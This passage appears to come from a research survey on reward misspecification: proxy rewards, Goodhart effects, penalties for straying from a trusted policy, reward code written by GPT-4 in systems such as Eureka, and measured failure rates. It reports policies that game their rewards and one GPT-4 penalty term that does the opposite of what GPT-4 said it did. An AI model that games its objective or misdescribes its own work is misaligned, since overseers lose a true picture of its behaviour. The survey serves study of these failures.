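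Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, and Pan and colleagues tried others. When the cars could choose their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same and the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, more testing for infection gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks hadn't done harm, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

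A proxy reward can lead to reward hacking even when it has a moderate positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 rollouts, once for a policy from the first 1% of training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was weaker after training but still clearly positive in most settings, including some where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only for the merging cars. Correlation is still informative, since pairs of rewards with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking.

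The abrupt shifts are hard to predict by watching a trend. Tests of the smaller traffic policies would have shown sensible merging and no sign of the stopped cars. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar surprise with a simulated running body called Half-Cheetah, where better optimisation produced a cartwheeling motion that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The five failures in nine are weak evidence of how often this happens with rewards that engineers write for practical use, because Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study misspecification.

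### When more optimisation helps

Four of the nine settings had no such fall, so stronger optimisation does not always make a misspecified reward worse. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and picked up more points by passing checkpoints, which raised both rewards.

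Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested the claim on a larger scale in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The researchers generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then declined. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, but it shows that a decline is common, though not inevitable.

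They also explain the cause of the decline, which a small example can show. Suppose a robot spends a fifth of each hour cleaning floors, a fifth cleaning windows and the rest idle. The proxy gives 2 points for a full hour of floors and 1 for a full hour of windows, while the true reward, based on what the owner values, gives 1 for floors and 2 for windows. At first the robot can use its idle time to do more of both. If it increases floor cleaning twice as fast as window cleaning, in proportion to the proxy's points, it runs out of idle time at 36 minutes of floors and 24 of windows, and the true reward has risen from 0.6 to 1.4. After that, it can increase the proxy reward only by cleaning floors instead of windows, which lowers the true reward to 1 by the time it cleans only floors.

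The proxy worked well enough while the robot had idle time to fill, but it did harm once the robot had to give up one thing for another. More generally, a policy meets many such limits, like a full hour or a joint at the end of its range. Each limit changes the direction in which the proxy reward can still grow, and the true reward may then start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as an angle. A smaller angle makes the true reward less likely to fall, while stronger optimisation makes a fall more likely because the policy meets more limits.

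Stopping training early can keep the true reward from falling as the proxy is optimised. If a designer can state the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, a formula gives the point beyond which some true reward within that angle would begin to fall. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, stopping there prevented the decline every time. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because training stops when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most would have kept rising. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer underestimates the angle.

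Results from language models also complicate the link between capability and harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller ones on its scores to serve as proxies. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then declined. Larger policies gained less from this training, but the gap between their proxy and true scores was about the same as for smaller ones. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks made the problem worse in most of their traffic settings, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task and on whether the extra capacity makes a new exploit possible.

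### Staying near a trusted policy

A designer often has a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of human driving or an imitation of human demonstrations. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to this trusted policy. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This standard is more practical than unhackability. The robot that ended up cleaning only floors would not count as a case of reward hacking, since its true reward rose from 0.6 to 1.

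The definition also explains how a sensible proxy fails. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good measure. Hardly any driver stops on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation contains almost no information about that behaviour, and optimisation led straight to it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when a policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the trusted policy. They prove that

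true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are improvements over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. D is the chi-squared divergence. It is calculated by dividing how often each state-action pair occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the trusted policy, averaging these ratios over the new policy's visits and subtracting 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and D = 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If the policy needed a D of 9 to reach the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.375, so the true reward might have fallen.

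Measuring visits is harder than comparing the two policies' choices of action in each state, which is the usual method for language models. But small differences in action can build up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A robot arm that moves one extra millimetre per step would be 20 centimetres off after 200 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward. Their experiments compared both kinds, using the setting of the penalty that worked best in each case:

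| Median true reward (higher is better) | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| Proxy with penalty on visits | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalty on visits achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that training on the true reward would have produced. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a tenth, presumably because the proxy had no term for political cost and staying near the trusted policy couldn't make up for its absence.

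These results are probably better than a designer could expect in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. They also found that the resulting policies still visited places the trusted policy rarely or never went, because the network that estimates the difference in visits had too little training. Their own method assumes the least favourable true reward that fits the correlation and trains the policy to do well under it. In their tests, it did better than the earlier method in the worst case and earned a similar true reward.

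A trusted policy can also help to detect reward hacking after training. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but none worked well on every task. In the pandemic simulator, a detector based on the average difference scored 45% at telling problematic policies from acceptable ones, below the 50% expected by chance. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88% there but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

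The choice of distance matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty for language models, which increases only slowly as a policy does something more often than the trusted policy did. Suppose that one attempt in a million under the trusted policy triggers a simulator fault worth a million points. A new policy that triggers the fault once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves the same, gains about 1,000 points per attempt on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006, and it does the job no better than before. The paper proved that such policies always exist when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. It also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true performance,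 and true performance has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise true performance without limit.

The results for whole policies assume that each action has a fixed outcome and that only the final state counts. These assumptions suit text better than robots, but simulators do produce extreme errors of this kind. Capping the reward prevents this particular failure.

Staying near a trusted policy also limits what a robot can learn. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues applies only to policies that keep to the states and actions the trusted policy visits. If the trusted policy never stacks one block on another, the bound does not cover a policy that does, and the designer would first need demonstrations of stacking. The designer also needs to estimate r, which requires someone who can judge the true reward for at least some of the robot's behaviour.

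## How is a goal in words turned into reward code?

The theory of misspecified rewards assumes that someone has already written a proxy reward. People have mostly written these by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% thought their rewards were suboptimal. In 2023, three groups instead used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI that newer models have since surpassed, to write rewards. Their systems, Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and Eureka, each turn a sentence into a program that computes a reward. Each group tried its system on nearly the same request, to open a cabinet door or drawer.

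*Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robot manipulation, also describes robots whose policy takes the sentence as a direct input and robots that use a language model to plan. The argument for turning the sentence into a reward is that people usually ask for outcomes, such as standing up, rather than motor commands, such as applying 15 newton-metres to a hip motor, and that language models are trained on very little text about motor commands.

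### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 twice for each request. The first call rewrites the request as a description of the motion by filling in a template, which the researchers wrote separately for each type of robot. For an arm with a five-fingered hand, the template has a blank for the object that the palm should approach and optional lines for lifting or rotating things and for opening or closing a drawer or tap. The second call turns this description into code that sets the parameters of a reward with a fixed form:

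R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ measures how far a quantity, such as the robot's height, is from its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns that difference into a penalty, which is zero when the quantity is at its target, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 can set the targets and switch terms on or off, but it can't create a new kind of term.

For the request "Open the drawer", GPT-4 produced two terms. One brings the palm to the drawer's handle, and the other sets the drawer to 1, meaning fully open. With the default weights that Yu and colleagues list, the reward is roughly

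R = −5 × (distance from palm to handle)² − 10 × (1 − q)²

where q is how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1. The system doesn't train a policy on this reward. A planner simulates short sequences of actions, sends the robot the start of the best one, and plans again at the next step. This is fast enough for a person to watch the behaviour develop and type corrections.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for the arm and hand. It solved 90% of them. For comparison, they had GPT-4 write programs that combined ready-made skills, such as closing the hand or moving it to a position, and these programs solved 50%. They counted a task as solved if the best of several generated programs solved it, so a single program works less often than these figures suggest.

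Without the motion description, GPT-4 often rewarded only the open drawer and left out the term that sends the hand to the handle. That reward is closer to the literal request, but it is too sparse to guide the planner.

### Writing the program freely

A fixed template limits what a reward can express, and somebody has to write a new template for each type of robot. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead lets GPT-4 write the reward as any Python program. The prompt contains the instruction and a description of the environment as a set of Python classes, which list the robot's parts, the objects and the quantities the program can use. It also suggests what a reward usually includes, such as the gripper's distance from the object and a penalty for large actions. In one version, the prompt also includes reward code that an expert wrote for the most similar task in a library.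 The system runs the program and returns any error messages to GPT-4 until the code works, which reduced the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the reward to train a policy.

Free-form code can contain conditions, such as rewarding an arm for lifting a cube only after the arm has grasped it. To test how much this matters, Xie and colleagues removed the conditional statements from experts' rewards for six tasks and kept the individual terms. The resulting rewards still worked on three fairly simple tasks but failed on the three harder ones.

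Policies trained on rewards written by GPT-4 matched or beat those trained on experts' rewards on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, in both success rate and speed of learning. Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithms to suit the experts' rewards, so the comparison probably favoured the experts. Policies trained on GPT-4's rewards also picked up and stacked cubes with a real robot arm.

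Their cabinet instruction states that a one-armed mobile robot needs to open a cabinet door, and that the task is finished when the door's position passes a target. With no example to copy, GPT-4 wrote this reward:

R = −0.4d + 0.4(q − q\*) − 0.2‖a‖ + b

In this formula d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, q is the door's position, q\* is the target and ‖a‖ is the size of the action. The last term, b, is 1 when the door is still and 0 when it is moving. GPT-4 presumably added it so that the robot would leave the door at rest, but the code gives the bonus whether the door is open or shut. If the door has to turn by 1.4 radians, the robot loses 0.56 points for each step the door stays shut but gains 1 point because it is still. The robot misses out on that point at every step while the door moves, so the bonus favours a quick swing, although the penalty on large actions favours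 a slow one. Xie and colleagues show a successful attempt at this task by a policy trained without an example in the prompt, so the flaw evidently didn't prevent learning.

The experts' reward for opening a cabinet door penalises movement once the door is open. When GPT-4's prompt included an expert's reward for a similar task, it wrote a reward with no term for keeping the door still. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's reward produced faster learning than the experts' reward. They attribute this to the omission, which made the task simpler by dropping something the experts had wanted.

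### Searching for a better reward

Text2Reward trains a policy on one reward function and then shows a person the result, while Eureka automates the trial and error. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the task sentence and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's observations, and asked for 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each and calculates the policy's fitness score with the benchmark's formula. It then returns the reward function whose policy scored highest to GPT-4, along with the value of each reward term and the fitness score at regular intervals during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they tried up to 400 reward functions for each.

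The statistics show which reward terms are influencing training. In one search, the goal was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and GPT-4's reward function combined a term for speed with one for upright posture. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 then rescaled both terms and added a penalty for large actions, which it described as saving energy. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

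Ma and colleagues tested how much this feedback contributed by withholding the statistics on individual terms and giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores. Across the nine tasks tested, the average score relative to experts' rewards fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for robots with many joints. Two rounds of 16 rewards also gave better results than a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

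Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that it outperformed the experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 tasks, and their detailed results show Eureka matching or beating the experts on 24. They also used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, after training it to turn the pen to random orientations. In the 29 tasks, the score used to compare Eureka with the experts had also guided its search, so the results mainly show how well Eureka can raise a given score.

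Eureka's cabinet task has the description "To open the cabinet door". The simulator's code refers to a drawer, however, and GPT-4 wrote a reward for opening the drawer:

R = 1/(1 + 20d) + e^(−20(l + r)) + e^(20x)

Here d is the distance from the hand to the handle, l and r are the distances from the two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open. This reward improved on training with the fitness score alone by about 12 times as much as the experts' reward did. Its correlation with the experts' reward was −0.30, which Ma and colleagues present as a sign that the search can find counterintuitive designs.

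### What the request leaves open

A person who asks a robot to open a cabinet usually doesn't mention where to pull, how fast to move or how much force to use. Each system's reward settles some of these questions and leaves others out:

| Left open | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward, with no example | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to hold it | Palm near the handle | Gripper near the handle | Hand and fingers near the handle |
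| How far to open it | Fully | Past the stated target, with more reward for going further | As far as possible |
| How fast | No limit | No limit, but a penalty for large actions | No limit |
| How much force | No term | No term | No term |
| What to do afterwards | Stay at the handle | Keep the door still | Keep the drawer open |

Xie and colleagues use opening a cabinet as an example of an underspecified instruction, because the robot can pull the door by its handle or its edge. Both work, but using the handle is less likely to damage the furniture or the robot. GPT-4 chose the handle in all three systems, even though none of the requests mentions one. It may have drawn on general knowledge about cabinets, but the people who described the environments had also made the handle an easy choice. The template in Language to Rewards lists the drawer's handle as a target for the palm, the programs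 in Text2Reward look up the door's position through an object called the handle, and the simulator code behind Eureka supplies a point for grasping the drawer.

Eureka's reward for being near the handle doesn't require the robot to pull the drawer by it. The two handle terms together add at most 2 points a step, while the opening term adds 1 point when the drawer is shut and about 2,440 when it is open by 0.39, the distance that counts as success. The handle terms help the policy find the drawer early in training, but a policy that later learned to hook the drawer's edge would lose almost none of its reward. The opening term also rewards speed, since opening the drawer one step sooner adds thousands of points, and nothing in the formula discourages a violent pull.

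When Yu and colleagues moved to a real robot, the movements their planner had found in simulation were too fast and forceful for the hardware. They wrote an extra reward term that penalises high hand and joint speeds and encourages the robot to move objects slowly. They had to supply this part of the goal themselves because neither the request nor GPT-4's code included it.

Force is harder to add because the program may not be able to measure it. Under Eureka's prompt, GPT-4 may use only variables that the environment provides. If contact force isn't one of them, GPT-4 can't penalise it, even when the request is to open the drawer gently. It could penalise speed instead, but an arm can move slowly and still press hard.

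These systems don't ask the user about such gaps before they write the reward. In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 is prompted to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value. That often gives a sensible answer. For one test request, to make the robot head towards the sun early in the morning, GPT-4 had to work out that the robot should face east. Filling gaps in this way also turned "open" into "fully open", without any sign to the user that there had been a choice. The choice is visible in the code, but much of these systems' appeal is that users don't have to read code. Yao and colleagues list ways of handling ambiguous language among the safety measures that robots still need.

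### What the fitness score leaves out

Eureka's search removes many bad rewards. In the cabinet task, the fitness score is 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise. If a reward led the robot to leave the drawer shut, the resulting policy would score 0, and the search would drop that reward once another candidate scored higher. The search would therefore keep a bonus for stillness, like the one in Text2Reward, only if the robot learned to open the drawer despite it.

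The score can't distinguish between policies that differ in other ways. A robot that eases the drawer open and one that wrenches it open both score 1. The search may even favour the rougher policy, because extra reward terms for gentleness can make learning harder. This seems to have happened with the experts' reward for a still door.

In another of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands are meant to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness score counts success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, without checking whether the kettle has tilted or any water has come out. Starting from an expert's reward with a success rate of 11%, Eureka produced one with a success rate of 91%. Both rates measure how often the hands brought the spout close to the bucket, so they don't show how often the hands poured.

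The fitness score sometimes contradicts the task description. In the DoorOpenInward task, the described goal is to close an open door. But the fitness score counts success when a distance between the door handles is greater than 0.5, which apparently means that the doors are open, as the task's name suggests. In such a case, a search that keeps the highest-scoring reward function will optimize for the score rather than the described goal.

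Mistakes in the code can survive for the same reason. In a task where a simulated hand turns an object to a series of target orientations, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The penalty begins when the object's speed of rotation, v, exceeds 5, and its size is

e^(−10(v − 5))

The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object well past the limit. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successes in a row. It counts only successful turns, so it didn't reveal that the new term did the opposite of what GPT-4 had described. Someone reading the program could have found the error, which is an advantage of reward code over a neural network, but the automatic search doesn't include that check.

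Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness score may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have no such score. They also tried a version in which a person's written comments replaced the automatic feedback.

### Later changes to the loop

Most later systems keep Eureka's cycle of writing rewards, training policies, evaluating them and revising the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 14 methods, most of them from this line of work. Several are designed to waste less training. CARD stores earlier successes and failures, and trains on a new reward only if that reward ranks the successes above the failures. ROSKA starts each new policy partly from the previous best one instead of from scratch. Other methods search more widely, because keeping only the best reward can discard useful ideas and later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing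 terms. For example, RF-Agent explores a tree of rewards, and REvolve maintains several separate populations of them.

Some methods add requirements that the goal sentence leaves out. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka for policies that will run on real robots, adds an instruction asking for stable, smooth motion. It then finds the range of physical conditions, such as friction, under which the policy still succeeds, and uses that range to vary the simulator during further training. Finally, it compares the resulting policies on the real robot. The added instruction can lead the language model to write reward terms that the goal sentence alone wouldn't have prompted. But if the fitness score doesn't measure smoothness, the search still doesn't select for those terms.

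Other systems replace the score itself. In its original form, REvolve shows people pairs of videos and uses their preferences to rate the policies, which suits tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. RDA, published in 2026, uses a vision-language model. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, rates how well the robot did each one using still frames from each policy's rollout, and gives written feedback for the next revision. The system keeps the reward with the best average rating. Its designers wanted to avoid policies that reach the goal but ignore the rest of the instruction, a failure that a plain success rate can't detect.

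A system for the racing game Gran Turismo compares driving agents in pairs. A vision-language model describes clips of the two agents, and a language model picks the better one based on the descriptions. A statistical method combines many of these choices into a ranking, and a person then comments on the top-ranked agent.

Ratings from these judges can reflect behaviour that nobody wrote into a formula. For the cabinet, a vision-language model could give a low rating to a robot that pulled the door by its edge, if the instruction or the model's own knowledge indicated that the robot should use the handle. A few still frames would give the model much less evidence of the door's speed.

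## How often do written rewards miss what was wanted?

Since 2021, several groups of researchers have checked each reward function in a defined set to find a failure rate, which can't be calculated from the published lists of striking failures. Their figures range from about 5% to well over half, largely because the groups counted different things.

### Experts on a small task

The survey that Ma and colleagues cited comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues. It found that 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were graduate students. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

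Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where the agent's goal is to avoid hunger, but it can't eat while thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose these numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each reward function directly, so that they could judge the functions separately from the learning algorithms. A function passed if its best policy kept the agent fed for as long as any policy could. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had been asked to write a reward that worked for every placement, so 53% of them failed.

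One participant ranked the four possible states and assigned rewards of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. When the agent gets thirsty at the food, it has to walk back both hungry and thirsty, which earns 1.3 points less per step than staying at the water, or 11.7 less in all. Each step of eating earns only 0.7 more than staying at the water. The agent would have to eat about 17 times per trip to make up the loss, but it gets thirsty about once every ten steps.

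Booth and colleagues report that 83% of participants ranked the states by how good they were, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. They consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Nearly all (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

Trial and error also fitted the rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that passed with the easier placements. Fifteen had rejected a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward function kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps over all of training, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted one. In a separate test of 5,196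 reward functions, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

The 53% comes from a single toy task and a one-hour session. Working engineers have more time, but they usually have to choose more than four numbers.

### Published rewards for driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied the reward functions in ten of them closely, usually by writing to their authors for missing details. It also proposed eight checks, most of which a designer can apply without training a policy. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

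| Problem to check for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is safe | 13 of 19 publications used shaping; none of the 8 they studied closely gave a guarantee |
| A ranking of drives that conflicts with people's | 7 of 9 reward functions gave more for a crash than for staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
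| Loopholes in trained behaviour | None catastrophic; one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting of an outcome | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 publications |

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the ranking can go wrong. At each step the car receives

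r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs is the change in how much of the car is on the sidewalk, and Δo is the change in how much of it is in the opposite lane.

Knox and colleagues compared the rewards for two ways a one-kilometre trip could go. In one, the car stays parked and earns 0. In the other, it drives 500 metres, reaches 60 kilometres per hour, leaves its lane and crashes, destroying the car. It earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the damage, which is as much as it earns by driving 0.02 millimetres. The crash therefore scores about 501 points more than staying parked, although almost anyone would prefer the parked car to a certain crash.

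Two of the nine reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash under each and still score higher on average by driving than by staying parked. One of them, for crossing intersections, gives −10.1 for a crash halfway across, −1 for not moving and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Driving scores higher if there are more than about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car could crash every 110 metres. Under the other, stricter function, it could crash about once every kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes.

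A reward with the wrong ranking won't necessarily produce a car that crashes. Under the CARLA reward, a completed trip earns 1,003 points, twice as much as the crash, so a policy that can finish safely gets a higher return by doing so. The ranking matters when a policy can't finish reliably, because training then favours continuing to drive over stopping, however likely a crash is. A small crash penalty may also be deliberate, because an unskilled policy can learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

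The researchers think trial and error may explain why they found no catastrophic loopholes. A designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward. Trial and error is less likely to expose faults that matter only in situations the designer never tested. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

### Gaming in generated reward code

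Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures among reward functions from two automated systems, Eureka and URDP. Eureka revises reward code to raise a fitness score. URDP, an earlier system by some of the paper's researchers, combines a language model's revisions with a statistical search. The systems worked on 20 simulated tasks for a pair of five-fingered hands, such as lifting a pot or taking the cap off a pen. They classified 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's as specification gaming. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's taught the policy almost nothing, and both reward and success stayed near zero.

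In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model included a reward term for the scissors being open. The policy learned to hold them slightly open, which kept earning reward without completing the task. The arm did much the same by hovering with the red block.

Yang and colleagues classified a reward function as gaming if the reward rose to a high level during training while the success rate stayed low. They give no numerical threshold for "high" or "low", so another team might get different figures from the same training runs. They also report percentages without the underlying counts.

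This method misses any gaming that also passes the benchmark's test of success. In the kettle task, for example, a policy could pass without pouring. The method can also count incomplete learning as gaming, because a policy that has learned to reach and grasp, but not yet to finish the task, may have a high reward and a low success rate. The percentages also seem to cover every reward function the systems generated, including those that Eureka's search would later discard for their low success rates, so the rate among the reward functions Eureka finally returns is probably lower.

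Yang and colleagues also tested rewards on recordings from a physical robot, which removes the effects of training. A person operated the robot remotely through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, which gave 625 pairs of a success and a failure per task. The researchers checked how often a reward function gave the successful attempt the higher average reward, which guessing would do in 50% of pairs. Reward functions that a language model wrote in one pass, without feedback, did so in 62.5% of pairs for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors.

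Their own method tells the language model which reward terms affected success in earlier training runs, and it scored between 94.5% and 99.6% on the same recordings. They designed both the method and the test, and they don't give a gaming rate for their method to compare with Eureka's 10.4%.

### Six systems under the same conditions

The broadest comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. They tested the systems Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R\*, the last of which recombines parts of earlier reward functions and readjusts their numbers. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Each system produced eight reward functions in each of five rounds and trained a policy on each one, except CARD, which trained about a tenth as many policies.

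The comparison covered 21 simulated tasks. Ten were arm tasks from Meta-World, and five used simple bodies from MuJoCo. Four came from Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a person with care tasks such as eating or brushing teeth. The last two, from HumanoidBench, were walking and crawling for a humanoid robot. REvolve did best on every set except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better, even though RDA chooses rewards from video and never uses the benchmark's score. The other systems showed no consistent differences large enough to rule out chance.

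The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately on nine of the tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward function by the version of the policy that earned the most of that reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- using task success as the fitness score
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

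Several more elaborate ideas had no clear effect, including putting advice on reward design in the prompt and using a larger population of competing rewards. The researchers started from RDA, tried 24 configurations on four arm tasks, and settled on one that added five choices. This system and a variant that ranks rewards by the benchmark's own reward took the top two places overall, even when the tasks used in development were left out.

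Further revision didn't generally bring the generated rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards. The researchers measured this distance for four systems, using a method that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of system and arm task, and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with the benchmark score. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that a good reward need not resemble the goal, but it also means the evidence of improvement comes from the scores.

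### Scores compared with human judgment

To check what the benchmark scores meant, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced them. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. The table compares the benchmark scores with the completion ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the clips fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

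| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average judged completion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

People's ratings correlate weakly with the scores on both the care tasks and the humanoid tasks, apparently for different reasons. People rated the care tasks higher than the scores did. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot, so the scores may have been more accurate than the ratings. Ratings were lower than the scores on the humanoid tasks, where the robots stayed upright and moved forward, as the benchmark rewards, but in ways the raters didn't accept as walking or crawling. Both correlations are imprecise, with 95% intervals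 of 0.00 to 0.76 for Assistax and 0.04 to 0.47 for HumanoidBench.

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for a successful attempt, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Example clips show the robots flailing. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second and low effort. It doesn't require the robot to step with alternate feet or face the way it is going.

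To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible for the strange policies, the researchers also wrote two control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward. People wrote that reward, and most of the systems use it to choose between candidate rewards on these tasks. The search could therefore reject a better reward written by a language model.

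In the Assistax benchmark, a scratching robot pushed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. Its reward includes terms for contact force, but the policy evidently earned enough from the other terms to score well anyway. The policy did poorly on a separate reward that represents the patient's preferences.

Across all the tasks, the raters gave 75 clips a high rating for completion, and 11 of these (15%) had a low rating for naturalness. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the 15% isn't an estimate of how often such behaviour occurs in practice.

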